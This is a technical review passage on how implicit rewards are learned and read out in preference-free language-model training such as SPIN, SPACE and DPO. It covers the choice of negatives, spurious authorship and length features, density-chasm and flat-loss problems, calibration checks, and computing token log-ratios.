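| Model's caption | Altered copy | Linear head | .689 |
| Human caption | Model's caption of the same image | Linear head | .360 |
| Human caption | Altered copy | Whole model | .582 |
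| Human caption | Caption of another image | Whole model | .559 |
| None | None | Nothing | .563 |

The untrained model in the last row ranks responses by their log-likelihood.

### Equal scores, different rewards

Two heads with the same benchmark score can have learned different rewards. To show this, Li, Fan and colleagues sorted the altered captions by how much the alteration lowered the score from CLIP, a separate model that rates how well a text matches an image. They trained one head on the quarter of the pairs with the largest drops and another on the quarter with the smallest.

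The two scored 59.7% and 60.3% on the five categories of Multimodal RewardBench used to compare heads. On the part of VL-RewardBench about hallucination (descriptions of things that aren't in the image), they scored 72.0% and 78.4%. On the reasoning part, the first scored higher, with 63.4% to the second's 56.8%.

Each head comes from a single training run, but the hallucination gap is probably real. The hallucination part of the benchmark has 749 pairs, so the gap would be nearly three standard errors even if the heads had been tested on separate sets of pairs. The reasoning gap, measured on 317 pairs, is under two standard errors by the same calculation.

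It is less clear what the two heads learned differently. CLIP processes only the first 77 tokens of a text, and the captions average 150 words. In 43% of the pairs, the alteration comes after that cutoff, so CLIP's score doesn't change, and the low-change quarter consists of such pairs. One head may therefore have trained on alterations near the start of a caption and the other on alterations near the end, although the sorting was meant to separate visible errors from invisible ones.

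The same negatives can also produce different rewards in different models. Scores on the safety and bias category of Multimodal RewardBench depend mainly on response length. With the same recipe, the head scored .998 on this category at 2 billion parameters and .187 at 8 billion. In repeated runs, the correlation between reward and length was −0.57 for the smaller model and +0.44 for the larger one.

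The smaller model's head gave higher rewards to shorter responses, even though the negatives were about 5% shorter than the positives on average, which would favor longer responses. Most of the altered captions are exactly as long as the originals, and these pairs don't determine how the reward treats length. That seems to depend instead on the frozen model's features.

Accuracy on the training task is weak evidence of what the head learns from the negatives. When each negative changed one word, the head picked out the original 82% of the time. When each negative changed every suitable word (13.6 on average), accuracy rose to 99.6%, but the score on Multimodal RewardBench rose only from .673 to .681.

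### Responses to other prompts

Training with captions of other images as negatives gave 99% accuracy in training and a benchmark score of .559, compared with .563 for the untrained model. With 4,711 pairs the standard error is about .007, so it is safer to conclude that the training added nothing, although Li, Fan and colleagues describe the score as falling below the untrained model's. They attribute the failure to a shortcut based on length and style. On the length-sensitive category, this model scored .224, compared with .451 for one trained on altered copies.

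A version with generated images had a similar result. When the negative was an image made from an unrelated prompt, the head separated positives from negatives 93% to 100% of the time, but it scored only 52.7% on MMRB2's text-to-image pairs, slightly below the 53.2% from always giving the more common answer. Training with negatives made by changing one detail of the prompt and keeping the same random seed raised the score to 56.0%. This is a small gain on 1,000 pairs, but it is in the direction the theory predicts.

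Results on web text seem to contradict this. Fan and colleagues also used negatives from other prompts, taking the continuations of other passages in the batch, and their reward models improved. They trained on 11 million tokens of web pages about mathematics (roughly 7,000 passages), starting from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion. The average gain on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for text reward models, was up to 7.7 points, and the gain on its mathematics questions was up to 16.1. Scores on safety and general questions also rose, although the training text was about mathematics.

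A reward model's score before training depends on the random weights in its new output layer, so Fan and colleagues tried five sets of weights for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The average score was about .26, with a 95% interval from .22 to .30. After training, the model scored .362. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached .570.

The most likely explanation for the difference between the two studies is how closely the negatives resembled the positives. A model can usually reject a caption of another image by topic alone. Topic would have helped less with the web passages, which were all about mathematics, and Fan and colleagues expect continuations in the same batch to share style and vocabulary too. No one has tested this explanation directly by training the same model on similar and dissimilar negative continuations and comparing the rewards. The studies also differ in their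 models, benchmarks and kinds of data.

The cancellation rule is related to a theorem by Fan and colleagues. According to Li, Fan and colleagues, the theorem gives the weight that the optimal score puts on a feature the reward should ignore, if the score can be any function.

Fan and colleagues also used their reward models for best-of-N selection, sampling N answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 5.2 points. Without the penalty on large scores, the gain was 2.8 points, and as N grew, accuracy eventually fell below that of a randomly chosen answer. Strong reward models trained on 26 million labelled pairs were still better in most settings.

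Their most informative control comes from reinforcement learning. They used the Qwen reward model to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and the Llama model's accuracy rose from .268 to .420. When they repeated the run with a reward model that had no reward training and a random output layer, accuracy still rose to .399, which is 13.1 of the 15.2 percentage points gained with the trained one. Across two models and two benchmarks, the trained reward was always better than the untrained one, but only by 0.7 to 2.1 points. The reward model did learn something useful for mathematics from the web text, but far less than the gain over the starting accuracy suggests.

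### Human captions against the model's own

*IRIS* (2026), which proposes a new version of self-play, points out that self-play on human demonstrations relies on the contrast between expert-written and model-generated responses. Li, Fan and colleagues tested the same contrast with their linear head, using human captions as positives and the model's captions of the same images as negatives.

The head's score of .360 is well below the .5 that guessing would give. The head was also worse than random at choosing captions in each of four tests. Li, Fan and colleagues sampled 16 captions per image and counted how often the chosen one mentioned an object that wasn't in the image. On average, this happened 42.3% of the time with the head and 39.1% with a random choice.

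They think the head learned to tell whether a person or a model wrote a response. Both responses in a benchmark pair come from models, and the one that looks more human is apparently more often the worse one. They don't explain why. People may include specific details because they have looked at the picture, which would teach the head to reward such details. A model that includes as many would be more likely to make some up.

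The second row of the table supports their interpretation. A head trained on the model's own captions against altered copies of them scored .689, about the same as a head trained on human captions against altered copies. So the model's captions work well as training data, provided that both captions in a pair come from the same source.

Captions from different authors also differ in length, however. The PixMo captions average about 150 words, while the same model's captions ran to 245 words in another of their experiments. The benchmark has a category that depends on length, so a preference for short responses may explain part of the .360 result. That preference is less likely to explain the bad choices among 16 captions, because shorter captions mention fewer objects and are therefore less likely to include a wrong one.

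A reward for authorship can be appropriate. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pretrains reward models to measure the difference between two policies, where a policy is whatever produces the responses. The reward then guides a model towards a target policy with the desired behaviour. Self-play has the same purpose. If the aim is to imitate people, the model should learn their length and style along with their accuracy, and the reward for doing so disappears once it has. The reward becomes a problem when someone uses it from a single round to decide which of two model-written answers is more accurate.

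### The model's own successes and failures

Pairing one model's correct answers with its own incorrect ones avoids the problem of authorship. Li, Fan and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt, sorted them with automatic checkers, and paired right answers with wrong ones. This gave 3,462 pairs, about 70% from question answering and the rest from captioning. For captions, the checker was CHAIR, which looks for mentions of objects missing from the image.

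The head trained on these pairs was better at choosing captions. The table shows how often captions mentioned at least one missing object, averaged over two sets of prompts and two caption-writing models.

| Which caption | Share with a missing object |
|---|---|
| The model's default output | 37.1% |
| Chosen from 16 by the 8B head trained on altered captions | 39.7% |
| Chosen from 16 by the 2B head trained on checked answers | 32.1% |
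| Best possible choice from 16 | 7.7% |

The improvement over the default output is 5.1 points (95% interval 3.1 to 7.1), about a sixth of the distance to the best possible choice. On VL-RewardBench, though, the same head scored .615 and the 2B head trained on altered captions scored .679, so anyone choosing between them by benchmark score would have picked the 2B head trained on altered captions.

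Li, Fan and colleagues used CHAIR both to label the training captions and to measure the result, so the improvement is only in mentions of objects that are not in the image. When they left out all the pairs from one set of captioning prompts and tested on that set, the improvement was 4.1 points, with an interval from 1.1 to 6.9. But they still trained on captions from the other set, which were also labelled with CHAIR.

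The drop in benchmark score may also be avoidable. At 4 billion parameters, a new head trained on 2,400 checked pairs scored .616 on VL-RewardBench, while the head already trained on altered captions rose from .680 to .690 after further training on the same pairs. Li, Fan and colleagues think the starting point still matters at this size because 2,400 pairs are too few to reach the optimum. With the smaller model and more pairs, it made almost no difference.

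Checked pairs also worked better in a similar experiment with generated images. A head trained on 3,000 checked pairs chose images that passed an automatic check 5.4 points more often than random choice (interval 0.5 to 10.3). The 2B head trained on altered captions was 6.5 points worse than random.

### What carries over to fine-tuned language models

A linear head is a much simpler learner than a language model. It applies the same 2,048 weights to every image and caption, so it can't treat a feature differently depending on the prompt. Li, Fan and colleagues show that, with a fixed penalty on the weights, the best head's weights point along a weighted average of the differences between positives and negatives, which gives the most weight to the pairs the head still gets wrong. If most of the differences come from authorship, they can outweigh the differences in accuracy, whereas a fine-tuned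 language model has room to represent both.

A more flexible learner's reward would still depend on authorship, because the density ratio depends on it when people write the demonstrations and a model writes the negatives. The learner would capture that dependence more faithfully. Flexibility didn't help with captions of other images, where the whole model was trained. So the authorship result probably holds in the same direction for self-play, though the figure of .360 doesn't carry over.

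The ranking of training sets may not carry over from a frozen model to a fully trained one either. With the model frozen, a head trained on altered captions beat one trained on RLAIF-V, a set of curated preference pairs, by 3 to 4 points on the categories used for comparison. When Li, Fan and colleagues trained the whole 2B model on RLAIF-V, it scored .613 on those categories, against .574 to .584 for the head trained on altered captions.

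They also fine-tuned the 2B model itself with DPO, using pairs of its own answers. This tests the implicit reward more directly, because DPO trains the log-ratio. They chose the pairs using the automatic checkers, by taking the answers that an altered-caption head scored highest and lowest, or at random.

| Training pairs | Captions with a missing object | Mentions of missing objects, as a share of all object mentions |
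|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 8.3% |
| Checked answers | 41.4% | 7.3% |
| Chosen by the head | 39.0% | 7.9% |
| Random | 41.2% | 8.2% |

Different kinds of pairs did best on the two measures, and random pairs did about as well as checked ones on the first. In random pairs, the positives and negatives have the same distribution, so the optimal model is the unchanged one. The apparent improvement of 3.4 points is about 1.1 standard errors if we treat the two sets of 500 captions as separate samples. The DPO loss also barely changed during training. This experiment is too weak to show whether the choice of pairs affects the fine-tuned model.

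Other fine-tuning studies provide some support for the authorship result, although they use preference training. *More is Less* (2025) compared two kinds of pairs for teaching a model to be safe with DPO. When GPT-4o wrote the preferred answers and the model wrote the rejected ones, a linear classifier could easily tell the two apart, and the paper attributes the training pattern to the model finding shortcuts. Safety was better when the model wrote both answers and a reward model ranked them. This resembles the captioning result, but the two kinds of pairs differ in ranking method as well as author. Across the study's datasets, pairs that were easier to separate didn't consistently give worse safety.

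The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) has a cleaner comparison, though it varies the positives. The model's developers used DPO to teach it to refuse unsafe requests. When the preferred answers were human-written refusals and the rejected ones were the model's usual responses, the model refused too often and forgot other abilities. When the preferred answers were refusals the model wrote itself under a special instruction, it learned to refuse unsafe requests without these side effects. The report attributes the side effects to the low probability the model gave to the human refusals. The cancellation rule suggests a related reason why the model's own refusals worked better. Because the model wrote both answers, they differed mainly in the refusal.

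In *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write book reviews in a particular user's style, using either other users' reviews or model-written reviews as negatives. They measured success by ROUGE-1, the overlap in words with the user's real review. With ordinary DPO, the score was .360 with other users' reviews and .332 with model-written ones. This is what one would expect if training against other people's reviews isolates the user's style, while training against model-written reviews also rewards sounding human.

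The other methods Jin and colleagues tested don't follow this pattern. One that selects pairs by their implicit reward rose from .302 to .339 when the negatives were model-written. For one of their own methods, ROUGE-1 rose from .375 to .386 but METEOR, another measure of overlap, fell from .344 to .299. The fall in METEOR casts doubt on their conclusion that model-written negatives can replace real ones. In any case, overlap with a reference text measures the model's writing, not its log-ratio.

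Some evidence also suggests that negatives should be updated as the model changes. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a model to avoid flawed reasoning without using correct answers. The model attempts a problem, then writes an instruction meant to make it reason badly about that problem, and training moves it away from the reasoning this instruction produces. Writing new instructions during training gave more stable and effective results than the other ways of producing them.

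The direct test of the theory would keep the demonstrations and the reference model fixed, change only the negatives, and then compare the log-ratios. None of these fine-tuning experiments does this, though the test needs no new method.

One remedy for unwanted features in preference training might also work in preference-free training. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, find that adding ties, which are pairs of equally good responses, makes both simple policies and large language models rely less on spurious features, and that some ties help much more than others. Preference-free training has no one to label ties, but it could imitate them by pairing two versions of a response that differ only in the unwanted feature and using each as the positive half the time. The pairwise loss on such a pair is lowest when both versions have the same reward.

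## Checking whether training reached its target

The optima derived earlier assume unlimited data and training that runs to completion. Real training has neither, so the implicit reward a model learns can be far from the one its loss defines, even when the loss is close to zero and the model separates demonstrations from negatives almost perfectly.

### When the negatives are too easy to spot

Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, demonstrate the problem with two normal distributions centred on zero. The data have a standard deviation of one millionth, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The true log-ratio is

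log [p(x) / q(x)] = 13.8 − w x², with w ≈ 5 × 10¹¹

The classifier was given the correct constant, so it had to learn only w, from 10,000 samples of each distribution. In a grid search over w, the value with the lowest loss was still far from the true one, which rules out a faulty optimiser as the cause.

The log-ratio crosses zero about 5 millionths from the centre, and a noise sample lands inside that boundary only once in about 240,000 draws. Among 10,000 draws, the closest sample is typically around twenty times as far from the centre as the boundary. Any curve that crosses zero in the empty stretch between the data and the nearest noise sample classifies almost everything correctly. The loss is lowest for a gentle curve that crosses just before that sample. The w for this curve is typically more than a hundred times too small.

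The error matters if we use the log-ratio as a reward. The true log-ratio is −36 at ten standard deviations from the centre, where the data never fall in practice. If w is 200 times too small, the estimate there is 13.6, almost the highest value possible. Yet the loss per pair of samples is below 0.00001 with either the correct w or the smaller one, compared with 1.39 for guessing.

Rhodes and colleagues call this the density-chasm problem. In their experiments it generally appeared when KL(p ‖ q) exceeded about 20 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). This is only a rough guide, since the divergence in this example is 13.3 nats. Collecting more data is an inefficient remedy because the error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially.

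Long responses can easily reach 20 nats. If demonstrations and negatives differ by an average of 0.1 nats per token, 200 tokens are enough.

Rhodes and colleagues propose building intermediate datasets between the data and the noise, estimating the ratio between each pair of neighbours, and adding the logs of those ratios. This gave a better estimate with 100 samples than the direct method gave with 100,000. Self-play also goes through a series of intermediate distributions, but its first round still compares the demonstrations with the initial model, so that round has to estimate the ratio between them without any intermediate steps.

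### Flat losses

*Analyzing and Improving the Optimization Landscape of Noise-Contrastive Estimation* (Liu, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) describes a second difficulty, which remains even with unlimited data. The paper analyses the exact expected loss when the data and noise are normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means R apart. If the model starts equal to the noise, its loss is log 2, or 0.69. The lowest possible loss is between half and twice exp(−R²/8). The KL divergence between the two distributions is R²/2, so the minimum loss is around 0.007 at 20 nats and around 10⁻¹¹ at 100 nats.

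The loss is extremely flat near such a minimum. Liu and colleagues proved that gradient descent with standard step sizes needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the distance between the distributions. Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the loss, has the same problem.

In the paired loss, the flatness comes from each pair's weight in the gradient, σ(−d), where d is the demonstration's score minus the negative's. The weight is 0.5 when d is 0, 0.007 when d is 5, and 0.00005 when d is 10. Once d reaches 10 for most pairs, training almost stops, whether the correct value is 10 or 30.

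In the normal example, Liu and colleagues solve the problem by rescaling the gradient to the same length at every step. RMSProp, the optimiser used in the SPACE experiments below, similarly divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of its size. This may help language models, but the proof doesn't cover RMSProp, and rescaling tiny gradients also magnifies their sampling noise.

### How close the negatives should be

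Dai and Du advise choosing noise that covers the data and lies close to them. Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen (2022) show in *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think* that the best noise is generally not the data distribution itself. They fixed the total number of samples and looked for the noise that minimizes the error in an estimated parameter. For estimating the variance of a normal distribution from equal numbers of data and noise samples, the best normal noise has 3.84 times the variance of the data.

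This is because some samples are more informative than others. Widening a normal distribution lowers its density at the centre and raises it in the tails, but barely changes it one standard deviation out, so a noise sample there gives almost no information about the variance. In the limiting cases that Chehab and colleagues could solve exactly, the best noise density is proportional to the data density times its sensitivity to the parameter.

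The result is hard to apply to a language model. The best noise depends on the data distribution, which is what we are trying to learn, and the experiments estimate one parameter rather than billions. Noise that matches the data is also a reasonable choice. With K negatives per demonstration, the estimate's variance is then 1 + 1/K times the minimum for any unbiased method using the same demonstrations. This is twice the minimum for one negative, 1.33 times for three and 1.14 times for seven.

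These results are about estimating p. If we want to measure log(p/q) instead, close negatives have a drawback, because the reward shrinks to zero as q approaches p while the sampling error does not. For example, if we have 50,000 demonstrations and 50,000 negatives, and about 1% of responses have some feature, sampling alone gives the feature's estimated reward a standard error of about 0.06. A true reward of 1.39 would be easy to detect, but if successive rounds of self-play halved it four times, it would be 0.09 and hard to tell from zero. Distant negatives leave a larger reward, but it is also hard to estimate.

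The way to avoid this problem, as with the shrinking rewards of self-play, is to train against close negatives and then compare the final model with the initial one.

### Benchmark results for SPIN and SPACE

Wang and colleagues compared SPIN's paired loss with SPACE's binary loss. They trained on 50,000 prompts with demonstrations for five rounds, sampling new negatives in each. They started from either Mistral-7B, a base model, or Zephyr-7B, a version of Mistral that had already had supervised fine-tuning. The table gives average scores on ten benchmarks.

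| Round | Mistral, SPIN | Mistral, SPACE | Zephyr, SPIN | Zephyr, SPACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 48.42 | 48.42 | 44.88 | 44.88 |
| 1 | 48.51 | 50.18 | 46.69 | 47.42 |
| 2 | 47.82 | 51.48 | 47.53 | 48.06 |
| 3 | 49.33 | 51.83 | 48.25 | 48.46 |
| 4 | 48.61 | 52.03 | 47.78 | 48.69 |
| 5 | 48.57 | 52.43 | 47.26 | 49.00 |

SPACE improved in every round, while SPIN peaked in the third round with both starting models, Mistral and Zephyr. After three rounds, SPACE led SPIN by 2.5 points with Mistral but only 0.2 with Zephyr.

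SPIN did somewhat worse here than in Chen and colleagues' test, which also started from a Zephyr model. On the six benchmarks they used, the average score rose from 57.4 to at best 61.2 in the rerun, compared with a rise from 58.14 to 63.16 in their test.

SPIN's decline on Mistral is also concentrated in one benchmark. About three quarters of the drop in the average score after round three comes from GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, where the score fell from 40.3 to 34.7. Wang and colleagues give one score per round without error bars, so some of the change may be variation between training runs.

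They also tried SPACE with one, three and seven negatives per demonstration. After three rounds the averages were 51.83, 51.83 and 51.75. This agrees with the theory, in which the number of negatives affects the path training takes but not the optimum. However, after the second round, scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 31.5 to 36.4 to 40.6 as the number of negatives increased, while scores on GSM8K fell from 45.4 to 43.0 to 41.3. Models with nearly equal averages can therefore behave differently, and presumably have different implicit rewards.

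Fresh negatives raised scores more than extra training on old ones. When Wang and colleagues kept training on the first round's negatives, scores levelled off below the second round's scores.

A model can score higher on a benchmark without coming closer to p. For example, when the negatives come from a weaker model, a model at the training optimum can answer correctly more often than the demonstrators, and would then score higher than one that imitated them perfectly.

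### Falling log-ratios of demonstrations

Wang and colleagues recorded log-ratios during the first round, which provide more direct evidence. Under SPIN, the average log-ratio fell for the demonstrations but fell faster for the negatives, so the gap widened. Under SPACE, the log-ratio of the demonstrations rose.

The two losses treat such a fall very differently, as these invented values show. The scale λ is 1, and SPACE uses one negative per demonstration.

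| Log-ratio of demonstration | Log-ratio of negative | Paired loss | Binary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| 5 | −5 | 0.00005 | 0.01 |
| −5 | −15 | 0.00005 | 5.01 |

The paired loss depends only on the gap, which is 10 in both of the last two rows. The binary loss has a separate term for the demonstration, which is large when the demonstration has become less likely. Demonstrations and negatives share words and phrases, so lowering the probability of a negative can lower that of a similar demonstration. With the paired loss, nothing raises the demonstration's probability again once the gap is wide.

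We can work out what the curves should look like. Adding and subtracting log p inside the average gives

average of log(π/π₀) over demonstrations = KL(p ‖ π₀) − KL(p ‖ π)

This average starts at zero and is highest when π = p. If it falls below zero, the model fits p worse than the reference does, as measured by the supervised fine-tuning loss.

The curve for the negatives is much less informative. If the negatives come from the reference model, their average log-ratio is −KL(π₀ ‖ π), which is negative for any model that differs from the reference, even one altered at random. In the four-response example, a model that reached p would average 0.45 on the demonstrations and −0.50 on the negatives.

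SPIN's curve can fall even when the model's answers become better than the demonstrators'. The fall shows that the model is moving away from p, and SPIN's optimum differs from p unless λ is 1. At λ = 0.1 in the example, the optimum gives the correct, polite answer A almost every time. The other 40% of the demonstrations become extremely unlikely, which brings the average down to −4.9. Wang and colleagues instead take the falling curve as a sign that the model is losing its ability to produce high-quality responses.

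A falling curve could therefore mean that SPIN is approaching its own exaggerated optimum, or that probability is moving to responses found in neither the demonstrations nor the negatives. Reading samples from the trained model would help to tell these apart, because they should resemble the most distinctive demonstrations in the first case and may resemble neither source in the second.

In SPACE's curves, the log-ratio of the demonstrations hovered around zero after the first round, while the gap to the negatives kept growing. By the formula above, the later rounds moved the model away from its previous version without bringing it closer to the demonstrations. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model found a potential optimum in the first round and then explored its surroundings. But if the first round had reached p, the next round's optimum would be the same model, and the gap would stay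 at zero. The benchmark average still rose from 50.18 to 52.43 over the later rounds, so something other than closer imitation, as measured by likelihood, improved the scores.

### Choosing harder negatives

If easy negatives stall training, one remedy is to pick harder ones as the model improves. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this in preference training with a method called MC-PO. For each prompt, MC-PO takes several candidate responses, computes their implicit rewards under the current model, and draws one as the negative with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. The title refers to contrastive divergence, an older way of training energy-based models with samples that approximate the model's own distribution.

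Hard negatives produce larger gradients. A pair has a weight of 0.73 when the negative scores 1 higher than the preferred response, about 110 times its weight when the negative scores 5 lower. MC-PO outperformed earlier methods on alignment benchmarks, and an online version did even better. These results come from preference data, so they are only indirect evidence about preference-free training.

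Selecting negatives in this way also changes the reward. Let q be the distribution of the candidates and s the model's score. With many candidates, the selected negatives follow a distribution proportional to q exp(s). If we then use the ordinary paired loss, the best score is the log-ratio of p to this new distribution:

s = log(p/q) − s + a shift, so s = ½ log(p/q) + a shift

Every reward gap is half what it would be with randomly chosen candidates. In the four-response example, the gap between A and D falls from 2.89 to 1.45. The order of the responses stays the same, but a gap of 1 now means p/q is 7.4 times as large for one response as for the other, instead of 2.7 times. We therefore can't interpret the size of a reward without knowing how the negatives were chosen.

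### Checks to run

#### Plot the two log-ratios separately

The first check is to plot the average log-ratios of the demonstrations and the negatives as separate curves. A plot of the gap alone would not show the difference between SPIN and SPACE. Both curves should use held-out prompts, because a model can memorise its training demonstrations. If the log-ratio rises for training demonstrations but not for held-out ones, the model has not come closer to p.

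The training loss belongs on the same plot. Rhodes and colleagues treat a loss that settles close to zero as a sign of a density chasm and stop the run. For a language model, such a low loss would be a reason to look for negatives closer to the positive examples before trusting the size of any reward.

#### Test the classifier's calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. The test for a paired loss uses held-out pairs, each containing one demonstration and one negative in random order. The model's probability that the first response is the demonstration is σ(s₁ − s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the scores of the first and second responses, computed with the same λ as in training. Among pairs with a probability near 0.8, the first response should be the demonstration about 80% of the time. If the observed rate is only 65%, the model's reward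 gaps are too large.

Calibration alone is not enough, because a model that gives every pair a probability of 0.5 passes the test. The held-out loss should also be well below log 2 if the demonstrations and negatives differ. Calibration should hold within groups too, such as pairs in which one response is much longer than the other, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in the overall figures.

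The calibration test is weakest for large reward gaps. A gap of 10 implies about one mistake in 22,000 pairs, so with 5,000 held-out pairs we would probably see no mistakes whether the correct gap was 10 or 20. The test can therefore confirm moderate gaps but not the extreme ones that a density chasm produces.

#### Retrain with new seeds

To see how much the reward depends on chance, we can train the model several times, each time with a new random data order and newly sampled negatives. We then compare the reward gaps between the same held-out responses across runs. If the gap between two responses averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.6, a single run will reverse their order about a fifth of the time. Large variation may also mean that the loss doesn't determine how the model rewards some feature. For example, the loss may leave the reward for politeness undetermined if each demonstration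 is paired only with an edited copy that keeps its style.

Several runs can agree and all be wrong. In the example with two normal distributions, almost every new set of 10,000 samples would give a value of w that is too small.

To detect an error that all runs share, we need a case where we know the correct reward. One option is to have a second language model write the demonstrations, so that we can compute log(p/q) exactly for any response and compare it with the learned reward. If the two disagree, training is at fault. Even if they agree, the result may not carry over to human demonstrations, which could be further from the model's own samples.

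## Reading out the reward and scoring new responses

Anyone with the trained model and its reference model can compute the implicit reward of any response, including one that neither model generated. The calculation is short, but using the wrong reference model or changing a response's length can alter the ranking.

### The calculation

Both models need the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), and the prompt needs the same format as in training. The steps are then:

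1. Append the response to the prompt, including the marker that ends the response, and run the text through the trained model once. At each position in the response, record the log-probability of the token that is actually there.
2. Do the same with the reference model.
3. Subtract the reference's log-probability from the trained model's at each position, add up the differences, and multiply the total by the scale factor.

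Scoring a response involves no sampling, so settings that reshape the probabilities, such as temperature, should be switched off. Leaving out the end marker would give a finished answer the same score as an unfinished one with the same words. Rounding also matters, because the score is a small difference between two large numbers. Many models run in bfloat16, a number format that represents values near −3 in steps of about 0.016. Over 500 tokens, errors of that size can add up to as much as a small reward gap.

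The invented example below scores two answers to a question about how most people in Southampton commute.

| Response | Token | Reference | Trained | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Probably by bus" | Probably | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.39 |
| | by | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| | bus | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| | end marker | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| | **Total** | | | **2.26** |
| "By car" | By | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.69 |
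| | car | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.18 |
| | end marker | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| | **Total** | | | **−0.69** |

With a scale factor of 0.1, the rewards are 0.23 and −0.07. Most of this gap comes from the hedge rather than from naming the bus. Suppose that after "Probably by", the probability of "car" also falls from 0.60 to 0.50 and that of the end marker stays the same. "Probably by car" then has a total of 1.39. Hedging therefore adds about 2.1 to the total, and naming the bus instead of the car adds about 0.9.

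These comparisons are valid only between responses to the same prompt, because of the prompt-dependent shift. The sign of a reward also doesn't indicate whether a response is good or bad. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues found that when the reference model had already been fine-tuned on the preferred responses, DPO training lowered the average log-ratio for both preferred and rejected responses, while the gap between them grew.

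### Which model to use as the reference

The denominator in π/π₀ should be the reference model that appears in the training loss, even if the negatives came from another source. With the paired loss, the optimum is proportional to π₀(p/q)^(1/λ), so λ log(π/π₀) equals log(p/q) plus a shift, whatever π₀ is.

The four-response example with style-matched negatives shows the error that comes from dividing by the noise distribution instead of the base model. Training from the base model with λ = 1 gave the responses probabilities of 0.32, 0.48, 0.08 and 0.12. Dividing these by the base model's probabilities and taking logs gives rewards of 0.47, 0.47, −0.92 and −0.92, which depend only on correctness, as they should. Dividing by the noise distribution gives −0.16, 1.35, −1.55 and −0.04. These values would suggest that the model had learned a reward of 1.50 for curtness, although the negatives were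 chosen so that style would cancel.

Other losses need different read-outs. When the optimum is p itself, as in supervised fine-tuning, log(π/π₀) estimates log(p/π₀), so to get log(p/q) we have to compute log q separately. This is easy if the negatives came from a language model that is still available. If the negatives were responses to other prompts, we can estimate q(y) by averaging the trained model's probability for the response over many prompts. T-SPIN has no reference in its loss, so its score is α log π.

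After several rounds of self-play, using the previous round's model as the reference gives the reward fitted in the last round. Using the initial model instead gives the sum of the rewards from all rounds, which is usually better for ranking responses because the last round's reward may be mostly noise.

Developers often don't publish the exact reference. In *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse a substitute performs. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning on two puzzle games. For each of 64 new starting positions, they sampled 128 attempts and picked one by its log-ratio. In Sokoban, a box-pushing game, selection with the true reference picked a successful attempt every time. With an earlier base model as the reference, selection beat random choice by only 4.1 points. Using the averaged weights of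 the base and final models as the reference recovered about 60% of the difference.

A substitute reference adds a term to every score, the log-ratio between the true reference and the substitute. Here that term contains everything the model learned in instruction tuning, which has little to do with pushing boxes. But averaging weights doesn't reliably fix this. In another test by Oh and colleagues, on customer-service tasks, simple averaging mostly made the scores worse, while a more complex merging method usually improved them.

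### Whether to divide by length

Suppose a 10-token answer has a total log-ratio of 2 and a 100-token answer has a total of 5. The long answer has the higher sum, but the short one has the higher average per token (0.2 versus 0.05). If training reached the optimum of SPIN or SPACE with λ = 1, the sum is the right measure, and p/q is about 20 times as large for the long answer. Dividing by length gives a different reward, which no longer estimates the log density ratio. Dividing by length does make sense for DFT2, whose loss uses a score per token.

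Zhang and Stratos (2026), in *ReNCE*, defend the sum for a different reason. They train a model on mathematics problems with a ranking NCE loss, using automatically checked answers and the previous model as the reference. Raw log-probabilities penalise long responses because every token adds a negative number, and they think averaging may over-correct. The log-ratio avoids both problems to the extent that length affects the trained model and the reference equally.

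The summed log-ratio still includes length effects that training introduces. At each position, the average log-ratio over tokens sampled from the reference is the negative of a KL divergence. If this divergence is 0.01 nats per token, a 100-token response sampled from the reference averages −1 and a 500-token response averages −5, regardless of content. For responses sampled from the trained model, the sum increases with length on average. The sum therefore depends partly on how long a response is and which model generated it. Comparing responses of similar length from the same source removes much of this effect.

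Some methods subtract a length penalty instead. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, describes one called DICE that builds the penalty into the implicit reward. The penalty may improve the ranking, but it reflects the user's preference about length rather than something the model learned.

### What one token's log-ratio means

Since the total is a sum over tokens, we might read each term as the reward for that token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues tried this with a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained by DPO to summarise Reddit posts. In a correct summary of a post about a job offer, they changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a management position. The token log-ratios changed mainly at the two errors. They hand-picked this example and call for larger studies.

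Their derivation also shows why the reading needs care. Let V(s) be the future reward that the best model can expect from the text so far, after the KL penalty. Then the log-ratio of a token a that turns text s into text s′ is

β log [π(a | s) / π₀(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

So a token gets credit for its own reward and for any improvement in what is likely to follow. This also follows from the probabilities alone, because the ratio π/π₀ for the opening words of a response equals the average ratio of all complete responses that begin with those words, weighted by how often the reference would write them. In the example, "Probably" has a log-ratio of 1.39 because answers beginning with it are, in total, four times as likely under the trained model as under the reference. If the demonstrators hedged mainly when their answers were right, some of that credit would be for being right.

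The credit given to each token is therefore not unique, since potential shaping can divide the same total among the tokens in many other ways. The log-ratio is a convenient choice because we can compute it without knowing V.

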